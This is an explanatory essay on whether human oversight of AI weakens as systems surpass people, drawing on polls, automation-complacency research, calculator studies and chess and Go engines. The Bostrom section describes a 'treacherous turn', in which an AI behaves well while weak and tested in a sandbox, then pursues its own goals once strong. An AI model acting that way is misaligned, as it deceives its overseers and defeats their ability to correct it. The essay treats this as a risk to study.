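# Do people grow more cautious or more deferential as AI systems surpass them?

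## What the question asks and what has been predicted

When a machine does a task better than people can, someone still has to decide how closely to check its work. Engineers and psychologists have studied that decision for decades in cockpits and control rooms. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question broader, because a single system may come to outdo people at many kinds of mental work. Some writers expect people to become more careful as the machines improve, while others expect them to stop checking.

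The answer is not obvious, because U.S. polls suggest that both chatbot use and concern about AI have risen. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT) in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording of the question in between. In a later Pew survey, 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

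More Americans use AI than a few years ago, and more of them worry about it. A person can dislike a tool and still use it every day because colleagues do or because it saves time. Neither figure measures whether users act on an answer at once, check it elsewhere or discard it.

### What it means to surpass people

In the simplest sense, a machine surpasses people when its average score is higher, but a machine with a higher average can still make more of the serious mistakes. Suppose a translation program and a human translator each handle 1,000 contracts, and the program gets 10 wrong while the translator gets 30 wrong. Five of the program's mistakes reverse the meaning of a clause and cost $10,000 each, but only one of the translator's does. Every other mistake costs $10. The program's mistakes then cost $50,050 in total, and the translator's cost $10,290. Whether the program has surpassed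 the translator depends on whether the client counts all errors or only serious ones.

Surpassing can also mean that people can no longer judge the output. In *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust among railway signallers, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) use "faith" for the part of trust that matters when the automation is more competent than its operator. The operator cannot evaluate the work and has to rely on a view of how responsible the system is. How much this matters depends partly on how soon the results come in. Nobody can redo a weather model's calculations by hand, but people can see the next day whether its forecast was right. With pension advice, they may have to wait thirty years to find out whether it was good.

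### Attitude, reliance and oversight

Much of the discussion uses "trust" for three things that can move in different directions. *Attitude*, which surveys measure, is what people say they think or feel about a system. *Reliance*, which shows in behaviour, is how far they use its output when they act. *Oversight* is checking the system's work and keeping the ability to correct, overrule or stop it. For example, a commuter might tell a pollster that navigation apps ruin people's sense of direction, yet follow one every morning without checking the road signs. His attitude is negative, his reliance is high and his oversight is close to nil.

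Balfe and colleagues measured attitude and behaviour separately. British signallers work alongside a program that sets routes for trains from the timetable. They can let it run, block it on a stretch of track, or set a route before it does. The researchers watched experienced signallers in four centres and recorded whether each was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated, and whether they sat up or leaned back while watching the screens. They measured trust with a questionnaire, which alone would have missed much of what they found. Signallers behaved quite differently from one another even when their workstations were in very similar circumstances, and some dimensions of trust differed between those who intervened more and those who intervened less.

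Oversight involves both monitoring a system's decisions and having the power to stop or reverse them. A supervisor with a working stop button may never look at the screen, and an auditor who reads every decision may be unable to reverse any of them.

The research literature also uses narrower terms, illustrated here by a pharmacist whose software proposes doses. The software's *reliability* is the share of cases in which it performs correctly, so it is 99% if the software proposes the right dose 99 times in 100. The pharmacist shows *deference* when she adopts the software's dose in place of her own judgement, whether or not that is wise. She shows *abdication* when she accepts the dose unchecked while remaining responsible for the prescription, and *vigilance* when she keeps checking and is ready to overrule the software. Her reliance is *calibrated* when she follows the software where it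 is likely to be right, say on common drugs for adults, and works out the dose herself where it is likely to be wrong, say for newborns.

Two of the terms describe errors people make with a machine that mostly works. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, for example when the pharmacist checks one dose in fifty although the program fails often enough to warrant checking one in five. *Automation bias* means following a wrong recommendation, or missing a problem, because one trusted the aid over other evidence. For example, she hands out the dose on the screen although the patient's chart contradicts it, or overlooks an allergy because no alert appeared.

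*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better, as when someone phones a colleague who is right less often than the program. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told the same advice comes from a person. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through reliance on a program, as when someone can no longer work out a dose unaided because the program has done it for them for ten years.

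Complacency is the hardest of these to define. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions agree that it involves a person monitoring an automated system less often than would be optimal, with performance failing as a result. Including the failure makes the definition somewhat circular, because complacency is supposed to explain the failure. Some researchers therefore leave it out and compare how often operators check the system with how often they should. Operators may also check too little for reasons other than trust. An overloaded operator may neglect a machine that she distrusts, and turning to other tasks may even be rational when the machine is highly reliable. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires some idea of how much checking is enough.

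### The arithmetic of checking

An invented case shows what the answer depends on. An office uses a program to process invoices. Checking one invoice costs *c*. A check catches a share *d* of the errors, and each error that nobody catches costs *L*. If the program errs at a rate *p*, a check saves *p × d × L* on average, so checking pays when

*p × d × L > c*

Suppose a clerk checks invoices processed by a program. Each check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $100. Checking saves money only if the program gets more than 1.25% of invoices wrong, which is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 100). At an error rate of 5%, each $1 check saves $4 on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same check saves only 8 cents, so checking every invoice wastes the firm's money. A decline in checking therefore doesn't prove complacency, because the clerk may have noticed that the program improved.

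Suppose the firm is impressed and lets the program handle payments where an uncaught error costs $10,000. At the same 0.1% error rate, a check returns $8, twice what it returned when the error rate was fifty times higher. Better systems justify less checking only if the stakes do not also rise, and people tend to give better systems more important work.

The share of errors a check catches, *d*, can also change. When the output is beyond the checker's understanding, a check may catch 10% of errors instead of 80%, which raises the break-even error rate at the original $100 stake from 1.25% to 10%. Checking can then stop being worth its cost because the checker misses most errors, even if the machine still makes many. An observer would find this hard to tell apart from a justified decision to check less.

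The clerk also doesn't know the value of *p* and has to learn it, largely by checking. If she checks 100 invoices and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 4% by the usual 95% standard. She would need about 300 clean checks to be confident that the rate was below 1.25%. With $10,000 at stake, the break-even rate is 0.0125%, and she would need about 30,000. These figures assume that the program doesn't change after she tests it.

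### A good record breeds trust

That assumption fails in a story from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Automated trucks, cars and military drones come into wide use and mostly work, but occasionally one crashes into traffic or fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement in the software. Some people call for tighter oversight and others for smarter systems, and the industry already has momentum, so it builds the smarter systems. Accidents then fall, and people conclude, with the data's support, that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

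Researchers then begin to test a program with general intelligence in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot act on the world. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects must argue against a long history of false alarms and a favourable trend. Large industries have a financial stake in the outcome, scientists have built careers on it, and the test results are as good as they could be. The researchers release the program, and disaster follows.

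Bostrom argues that greater intelligence can make weak systems safer and strong ones more dangerous. In what he calls a "treacherous turn", a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to get away with it. The system may intend to deceive people from the start, but it need not. For example, a program whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will please him in ordinary ways until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in his brain would work better. In either case, the error rate people measured on the weaker system doesn't predict the stronger system's error rate, however many checks the weaker one passed.

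Bostrom's story contains a claim about machines and a claim about people, and one could be true without the other. People may well infer from a good record that machines are safe, and relax, even if no machine ever turns on them. The people in the story also have good reasons to relax, since they are following the evidence they have.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), gave an early warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people could lose effective control of machines they had built. He emphasized speed, because a machine may act so much faster than its users can think that they understand its mistake only after the damage is done.

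### Competition and convenience hand over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without trusting AI or being suddenly betrayed by it. A firm that keeps strict human oversight of its investments and supply chains will decide more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers to that rival. Governments face the same pressure from other governments, especially in defence. The pressure is gentler in private life, where a program offers more patience and affection than other people can spare. Each choice to rely on AI makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who refuse fall behind.

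In the invoice office, competition raises *c*, because the cost of a check now includes business lost to competitors during the check. The firm also counts in *L* only the losses it bears itself. If a mistake costs $100 in total and the firm bears $10 of it, the firm's break-even error rate is 12.5%, ten times what it would be if the firm bore the whole loss. Managers can therefore be very worried about the program and still find that checking costs the firm more than it saves.

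Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and agree to stop, because the pressures spread from one part of society to the next. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion. A state funded by taxes from AI has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. Meanwhile, people may become richer as the economy grows, which would hide their loss of influence.

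People who do try to oversee AI systems may find the systems' work too fast, large and complex to follow, and may need more AI to review it. Oversight boards could continue to exist but control very little. People's skills could decline early, since firms and workers have little reason to invest in abilities they expect a machine to take over.

The paper also challenges reasoning about AI by analogy with older machines. The calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to understand what to calculate and what the result meant. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems increasingly do both the arithmetic and the reasoning about when to do it, so the worker has no higher task to move up to. They present all this as a risk, not a certainty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption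 these scenarios share.

### People respond once danger is visible

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Schubert (2016) argues that forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would avert a bloody revolution. Later forecasters predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would fail everywhere at the turn of the year 2000. Schubert thinks that in most or all of these cases, catastrophe could have come if people had not worked hard to prevent it, and that the forecasters failed to account for this work. He calls this error "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume too often that people will not act to prevent a disaster.

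He gives two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than reasoning about how people will act to break it. The second is that people confuse predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. A flat prediction of disaster may move people more than a conditional warning, because people who hear "unless somebody acts" expect that somebody will. If the prediction leads people to do enough to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false.

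Schubert does not conclude that all will be well. The bias is one consideration among several, and people who study catastrophic risks may have corrected for it already, or corrected too far. Optimistic forecasts may defeat themselves too. He also lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it;
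- it is visible but not striking enough to displace more immediate concerns;
- conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a response;
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Under the second of these, Schubert lists the financial crisis and, with a "possibly", artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One reader replied that properly testing the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to gather. Others offered counterexamples such as the First World War. Schubert answered that sleepwalking does occur and that his claim was about how often people expect it.

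Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked in 2013 whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". The hopeful case, which he set out without endorsing, was that visible signs would come before human-level AI, leaders who saw the signs would take safety measures, and the measures would be good enough. He doubted all three claims. He saw more than a 10% chance that no visible signs would come first, and he thought that elites often fail to act effectively even after plenty of warning. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he gave his own answer as "probably not".

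### Institutions adopt slowly and keep control

In their 2025 essay *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. A new method has to become a product, and people then have to change their habits around it. Electrification hardly showed in the productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people neither to drift into danger without noticing nor to avert it at the last minute.

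Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason is that testers cannot anticipate every condition a complex model will meet in use, and regulators slow adoption further.

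On this account, people keep control of AI mainly because doing so is profitable, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using in a business. The essay cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay grants that markets fail when a company can push the cost of its accidents onto others, like the firm above that bears $10 of a $100 loss. It looks to regulation to correct this, and cites food safety, mining and aviation as industries where regulation has done so. It excludes military AI from the analysis and concedes that social media went worse, partly because harms are so hard to trace to the product.

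Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a human to approve every action of an AI system will usually either turn the human into a rubber stamp or cause the system to lose out to a less safe competitor, which is close to the view of Kulveit and colleagues. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they expect less demanding forms of oversight to take over, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks odd, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, and strict limits on what a system can access. In the invoice example, these would lower *c* enough to keep checking worthwhile. They expect such control to make up a growing share of human work because they believe few real-world tasks resemble chess, where a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it.

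### What each prediction implies

None of these authors wrote in terms of attitude, reliance and oversight, so the table restates their predictions in those terms. Some cells are inferences from the mechanisms they proposed.

| Prediction | Attitude | Reliance | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: a good record breeds trust | Worry fades as accidents become rarer, and those who still warn lose their audience | Grows with the record and extends to more powerful systems | Tests continue, but people treat good results as a reason to loosen control |
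| Kulveit and colleagues: competition and convenience hand over decisions | May stay wary, with little effect on what happens | Rises whether or not people trust the systems | Shrinks, or survives in form without real control |
| Schubert: people respond once danger is visible | Worry rises when people can see the danger | Falls, or becomes more selective, where the danger is plain | Tightens after warnings, less so where the danger is hard to observe |
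| Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions adopt slowly and keep control | Matters less than incentives and rules | Spreads slowly where errors are costly and faster where they are cheap | Persists, and moves from approving each action to audits, monitoring and built-in limits |

If public worry and use of AI rise together, that fits every row except Bostrom's fairly easily, so opinion polls can do little to distinguish the other three. How people behave after a visible failure would distinguish them better. On Bostrom's account, people respond to an accident with a smarter machine and are won over when accidents then fall. Kulveit and colleagues would expect alarm and then a return to business, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Tighter checks would fit both Schubert's account and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as normal technology*. Schubert would expect the checks to follow the scare,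 while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a good part of them to be in place beforehand, wherever a mistake would hurt the people running the machine.

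## Pocket calculators

During the 1970s, pocket calculators, which could beat almost anyone at arithmetic, became cheap enough for children to own. American parents and teachers argued for the next 25 years over whether children should use them in school. The dispute was mostly about deskilling. They feared that children who relied on calculators would never learn to do sums, and few worried that the calculators would get sums wrong.

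### The classroom dispute

Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, reports that the price of a pocket calculator fell from hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s to as little as $8 in 1976. Schools then had to decide how to handle a machine many pupils already had at home. One administrator said in 1976 that the danger might lie in "the school not dealing with the question because the kid has them anyway". A Cincinnati teacher who liked calculators still wanted them kept out of class until junior high school, and a teacher in Texas complained that pupils' skills might deteriorate.

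The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the teachers' professional association, encouraged the use of calculators in classrooms in 1974. In 1980 it urged schools to "take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers at all grade levels" (quoted in *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet*, 1986). But *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) cites a 1982 review in which fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons.

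In April 1986, at its annual conference in Washington, the council adopted a policy recommending calculators "at all levels" of school mathematics and using the time saved for understanding and problem-solving. A small group of teachers demonstrated outside the hotel. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, reported that one of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Their leader, John Saxon, an Oklahoma publisher of back-to-basics textbooks, had a commercial interest in the outcome.

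Saxon told the Los Angeles Times (*Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*) that calculators had a place in high school and perhaps in junior high. He believed that a child who got one too early would treat it as "a magic box" and resist the tedious practice that builds a sense of number. He thought people needed that sense to use a calculator intelligently, so they had to learn to do arithmetic themselves before they could oversee the machine.

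His opponents agreed with more of this than the signs suggest. Marilyn Suydam, an education professor who had run a national centre for calculator research, wanted schools to spend less time on long division and more on estimation, which lets a pupil judge whether an answer is roughly right. NCTM's *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999), by three other supporters of calculators, later gave an example. Before multiplying 2.7568 by 345.8972 on a calculator, a pupil should estimate the answer in her head as about 3 × 300, or 900. If the screen then shows 95 or 9,536, she knows she has misplaced a decimal point. Both camps wanted children to be able to catch mistakes, but they disagreed about how much hand arithmetic that required.

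Parents were harder to persuade. Suydam noticed that parents who insisted on computers in schools often opposed calculators, fearing that their children would never be able to do without them. In 1986, parents in Kansas objected that children could "cheat", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). Two years later, the council asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse calculators in lessons and related examinations. *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988) described the argument that followed as the longest of their annual meeting.

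Acceptance came gradually and with conditions. By 1999 many high schools required pupils to have graphing calculators, which can draw functions as well as compute. None of the more than 360 readers who answered a survey for the council's 1999 publication wanted calculators out of schools, but most thought pupils should first learn to do the relevant mathematics by hand. California's draft guidelines advised against calculators before sixth grade, and the state's tests excluded them through eleventh grade. British Columbia, by contrast, let up to 15% of the questions in a final-year examination depend on a graphing calculator.

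Calculators changed little after that. Everill describes how Texas Instruments won over teachers with a calculator that had limited functions and stayed the same from year to year. Its TI-84 Plus dates from 2004 and is still in use, partly because examiners can allow it without also giving students access to the internet or AI. Rules like this protect people's skills by making them work unaided on some occasions, but nobody designed them to catch the calculator's errors.

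### What the classroom studies measured

Researchers tested the fear of deskilling many times, typically by comparing the test scores of pupils who used calculators with those of pupils who studied the same material without them. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published an analysis combining 79 such studies from 1969 to 1982. According to Ellington's description of the results, pupils of average ability who had used calculators did better on later paper-and-pencil tests of both computation and problem-solving, except in fourth grade, where they became worse at computation. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost on paper-and-pencil tests.

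Hembree and Dessart took the fourth-grade result as a reminder that calculators might not suit every age and topic. They had little evidence about the youngest children, since few of the studies covered kindergarten to second grade.

Ellington, also a student of Dessart's, repeated the exercise with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. She expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Pupils who could use calculators in the test did better. In tests without calculators, pupils of low ability who had used them in lessons were about 0.30 better at computation, a modest gain, while pupils in mixed-ability classes did about as well as those who had never used one. Problem-solving improved slightly, by 0.12. Pupils who had used graphing calculators scored 0.27 lower at computation, but Ellington calculated that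 two more studies showing no effect would have made that figure statistically insignificant.

These results count against the protesters' prediction that classroom calculators would ruin arithmetic, at least over the length of a typical study. They don't show what happens after decades of use. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites more recent work that links calculator use with weaker mathematical skills. This could be because calculators weaken skills or because people with weaker skills use them more.

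The two reviews also didn't measure whether pupils check a calculator's answers. They measured achievement and attitude, and "attitude" mostly meant how pupils felt about mathematics and their own ability at it. (Ellington reports better attitudes in her abstract, but in her detailed results the improvement was statistically significant only for graphing calculators.) Achievement scores don't show whether pupils check answers, since a pupil can pass a test of long division and still copy whatever appears on a screen. Estimation skills would have been closer evidence. Ellington meant to examine them but found no usable data in any of her 53 studies, and Hembree's result was positive but not statistically significant.

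An Australian project in the 1990s followed about 1,000 children for three years while they used calculators before learning the standard written methods. They did better overall than a control group, including at mental computation, so early use of calculators need not take away the ability to check a calculator's answers. The results don't show whether people use that ability.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

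LaCour and colleagues measured checking directly by programming an on-screen calculator to display wrong answers. Reys and colleagues in 1984 and Glasgow and Reys in 1998 had already used this method to see how far numerate people defer to a calculator.

In Study 1, 240 undergraduates in Louisiana solved problems on a computer, supposedly to help test a tutoring program. Half of them had an accurate calculator. For the other 120, the calculator added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth of six problems, so they saw it work properly twice before it first went wrong. The third problem was 1,994 minus 1,942, and the screen showed 60 instead of 52. The fifth was 6,766 divided by 12, and the screen showed 648 instead of 563.83.

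Anyone could have caught either mistake in a few seconds. Four minus two is two, so the answer to the subtraction has to end in 2. Twelve times 600 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766, so the answer to the division has to be below 600.

The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the whole problem at least twice, or if they saw the wrong answer but entered the right one. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21%) showed suspicion, as did 8 of the 109 (7%) who used it for the division. When a screen at the end invited comments on the experience, 4 of the 120 students said they had suspected the calculator. This probably understates their doubts, since nobody asked them directly whether the calculator had made mistakes. Among students with a calculator that worked correctly, fewer than 2% retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division,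 so people rarely rechecked out of habit.

LaCour and colleagues also varied the wording of the problems. Half of the students got them as everyday situations, so the subtraction problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. The other half saw only numbers and symbols. Some students also had to wait four seconds for each answer, which might have tempted them to estimate it themselves. Neither the wording nor the delay had a significant effect. Students who scored higher on numeracy, measured with 28 questions on understanding and using numbers, were more likely to become suspicious, but they used the calculator just as readily as the others.

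For Study 2, the researchers made the mistakes much larger. Of the several sizes they tried in pilot tests, only an error of 120% made students substantially more suspicious. The calculator now gave the grandmother's age as 114. The researchers also added two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator gave a negative answer for the product of two negative numbers, and an answer for 0.5 × 0.9 that was larger than either number.

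The 120 Texas Tech University students who took part were suspicious much more often than participants in Study 1, though most still accepted the wrong answer to the division problem. More numerate students were again more likely to be suspicious. This time concrete wording also raised the odds of suspicion, by an estimated factor of about eight.

The size of the error alone seems to have mattered much less. Comparing the studies, LaCour and colleagues found that students who saw only numbers were not significantly more suspicious of a 120% error than of a 15% error. Most people know roughly how old a grandmother can be, but 114 doesn't stand out as the difference between two four-digit numbers.

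Press coverage missed the difference between the two versions of the problem. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of respondents showed no suspicion when told that a woman was 114 years old. Half of the students were given a bare subtraction that didn't mention a woman, and the published percentages combine the two groups.

Study 3 tested whether the earlier results were due to students not caring enough. The researchers repeated Study 2 with 122 students and promised $5 gift cards to 12 of those who scored in the top 15%. These students did better on the numeracy questions than those in the earlier studies, which suggests that they tried harder. But they were not significantly more suspicious of the calculator than the students in Study 2.

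| Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Suspicious in Study 2 | Suspicious in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

However, the prize was small, with twelve $5 cards among 122 students, or about 49 cents each. People might check more carefully when working out their own tax or a child's dose of medicine.

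A visible error led some students to check or correct the calculator's answer. But LaCour and colleagues found no sign that students who had doubted one answer used the calculator less on the problems that followed.

The students had reason to trust the device, because a working calculator almost never makes an arithmetical mistake and checking its arithmetic gains little. But people do press the wrong keys and choose the wrong operation, and the rigged answers stood in for mistakes of that kind.

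One problem in Study 2 shows how this happens with a calculator that works correctly. The researchers asked for the value of −5.25², which is negative by convention because the square applies only to 5.25, not to the minus sign. Only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25 and wrongly reasoned that the minus signs would cancel. Another 18% typed −5.25 × −5.25 and accepted the positive result. The calculator's result was correct for the expression they typed, but that expression differed from the one in the problem.

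Students recognize the risk of such slips when asked. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013) asked 111 advanced high school calculus students why they would trust a solution produced with or without a graphing calculator. The students' reasons included the possibility of careless errors and the importance of checking one's work. These students were not the ones given the rigged calculator, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can value checking and still seldom do it.

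LaCour and colleagues found that students accepted wrong answers from a calculator even when a quick mental estimate would have exposed them. The researchers did not give anyone the same wrong answers from a classmate or a printed sheet, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether people trust calculators more than other sources.

### Is AI "just another calculator"?

People who favour AI in schools often point to the calculator dispute, but Everill thinks they misread its history. In their account, parents and teachers worried, calculators came in anyway, and the worries now look silly. Everill says teachers did not simply give in, since they got a limited machine and a say in when pupils could use it. She adds that AI keeps changing while companies push it into homework, and that some companies sell it as a way to avoid the thinking altogether. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' objection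 that AI takes over the reasoning too.

Another way to test the comparison is to ask why it is reasonable to trust a calculator. Three conditions seem to matter, and general AI systems such as chatbots meet them to different degrees.

Calculators have a public specification. Everyone can agree on what 6,766 divided by 12 is, and the rules for working it out are in any textbook. Users may not know in what order a given model carries out operations, but they can look that up in the manual. A general AI system has such a specification only for some tasks. If a user asks it for the capital of a country, there is a right answer. If they ask which of two job offers to take or how to summarize a contract, no rule determines the correct response, so they may be unable to tell whether the system has made a mistake.

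*Near-perfect reliability on a narrow task.* A calculator that divides correctly today will divide correctly tomorrow, and its owner uses it only for arithmetic. A general system takes on thousands of kinds of task, and it may do very well at one and badly at another that looks similar to the user. Its record on spelling is weak evidence about its legal advice. Its maker can also change the model without changing its name, and then part of the record people have seen comes from a different system. A fixed version that someone has tested thoroughly on one task could meet this condition, but a general system as a whole does not.

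A calculator's answer is easy to check independently with a mental estimate, a pencil or a second calculator. The effort needed to check an AI's answer varies enormously. Anyone can run a short program on a few examples, or open a page to see whether it contains a sentence that a chatbot quotes, but checking a summary of fifty research papers may take as long as writing one. Asking a second chatbot is easy, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if both were trained on similar material.

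The results with the rigged calculator make the last of these conditions less reassuring. Every student could have checked the answers in a few seconds, but most did not. In ordinary life this does little harm as long as people press the right keys, because calculators are almost always right. Their reliability protects users far more than checking does. People who carried the same habit over to a less reliable system would lose that protection and might not notice, especially if no answer looked as odd as a grandmother of 114. Experiments with deliberately wrong chatbots, discussed later, test whether people do carry the habit over.

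The comparison does hold for some uses. If a chatbot passes a sum to an ordinary calculator program and shows what it entered, the user has as much reason to trust the arithmetic as she would with a pocket calculator. She still has to check that it entered the right sum. Nearly all the students got that part wrong with −5.25².

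## Chess and Go programs

Professional chess and Go players made their living from a skill at which programs surpassed them, and they had good reason to doubt the machines. They now study with programs every day. Records of individual moves in both games go back decades, so researchers can compare what players said about the machines with how their own play changed.

### Suspicion and shock

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. During the match he became sure that IBM was cheating by having a strong human player help choose the machine's moves, but he never proved it. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, argues that the accusation was plausible at the time. Chess masters had helped programmers write the rules that such machines used to evaluate positions, but much of what masters know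 is hard to put into rules. A machine could consider more than 10 million positions before a move, compared with about 100 for a grandmaster, yet it played weakly in quiet positions that called for a long-term plan, so a person with good judgement could have improved its play.

Go players could feel safe from computers for longer than chess players could. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a large grid to surround territory, and there are far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach to work. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had developed the search method that the best Go programs used, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start, but it took only about a year and a half.

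Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best Go players, faced AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, in Seoul in March 2016. He had looked at its games from five months earlier, when it beat the European champion. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, he rated it a top amateur and predicted that he would crush it. He may have judged those games correctly, but DeepMind had kept training the program since.

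AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes move 37 of the second game, which almost all commentators said no human would play. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind, and he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

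Some South Koreans spoke of the end of Go. *Professional study groups wither*, an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), reports that the Go world was sharply divided over whether to adopt AI. Opposition faded after DeepMind published its research, and professionals began to analyse their games with programs such as KataGo, which anyone can download. Their study groups dwindled. Kim Tae-hoon, a professor at Sogang University, told the same newspaper that shock came first, then fear and finally use (*"Humans are finished"*, 2026). Both accounts date from ten years after the match, when people knew how things had turned out, so they may make the change look smoother than it was.

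Lee himself retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In 2026 he gave Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review a reason that had less to do with losing. He had learned Go as an art, he said, "but if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". The quotation appears in Matovic (2026), *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a forum thread about Kim's article. Yeon (2026) reported in *I too lost my job to AI*, written for a Korean financial newspaper, that Lee now describes himself as someone who lost his job to AI but says there is no need to panic.

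### People and engines as partners

Soon after his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each side is a person using a chess program, or engine. The person would supply the strategy and the engine would catch the tactical mistakes. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one, beating teams that included grandmasters. People often cite that result as proof that humans and machines do best together.

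*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional chess tournaments, tournaments for human–engine teams and tournaments for engines. Adopting engines made the players' traditional chess abilities obsolete as a source of advantage, and winning depended on a different skill.

Whether a human partner helps an engine depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a player overrules the engine ten times in a match. If six of those changes improve the move and four make it worse by the same amount, the team gains. If the engine improves until only one change in ten helps, the player should stop overruling it.

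The gap in strength is now very large. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a difference of *D* points gives the weaker side an expected score of

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))*

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Anicker gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached, by Magnus Carlsen, and 3642 as the estimated rating of Stockfish, the best engine, in April 2025. The difference of 760 points implies that Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.2 points in 100 games, or two or three draws and no wins. That is only a rough guide, since people and engines earn their ratings against different opponents.

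Correspondence chess tests whether people can still notice things that a stronger engine misses, because players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Nearly every game in top events now ends in a draw. If people still added much, the best of them should regularly beat opponents who just copied the engine's moves.

The many draws suggest that people add little to the engine, but don't prove that they add nothing. Chess is probably a draw unless one side makes a serious mistake, so a person could improve slightly on the engine's moves without winning more games. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title who called the computer "impossible to beat even if you use another computer against it". He said that ten years earlier he would have taken on a supercomputer with an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge. By 2024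 he was no longer sure that he would be of any use to a supercomputer as a partner.

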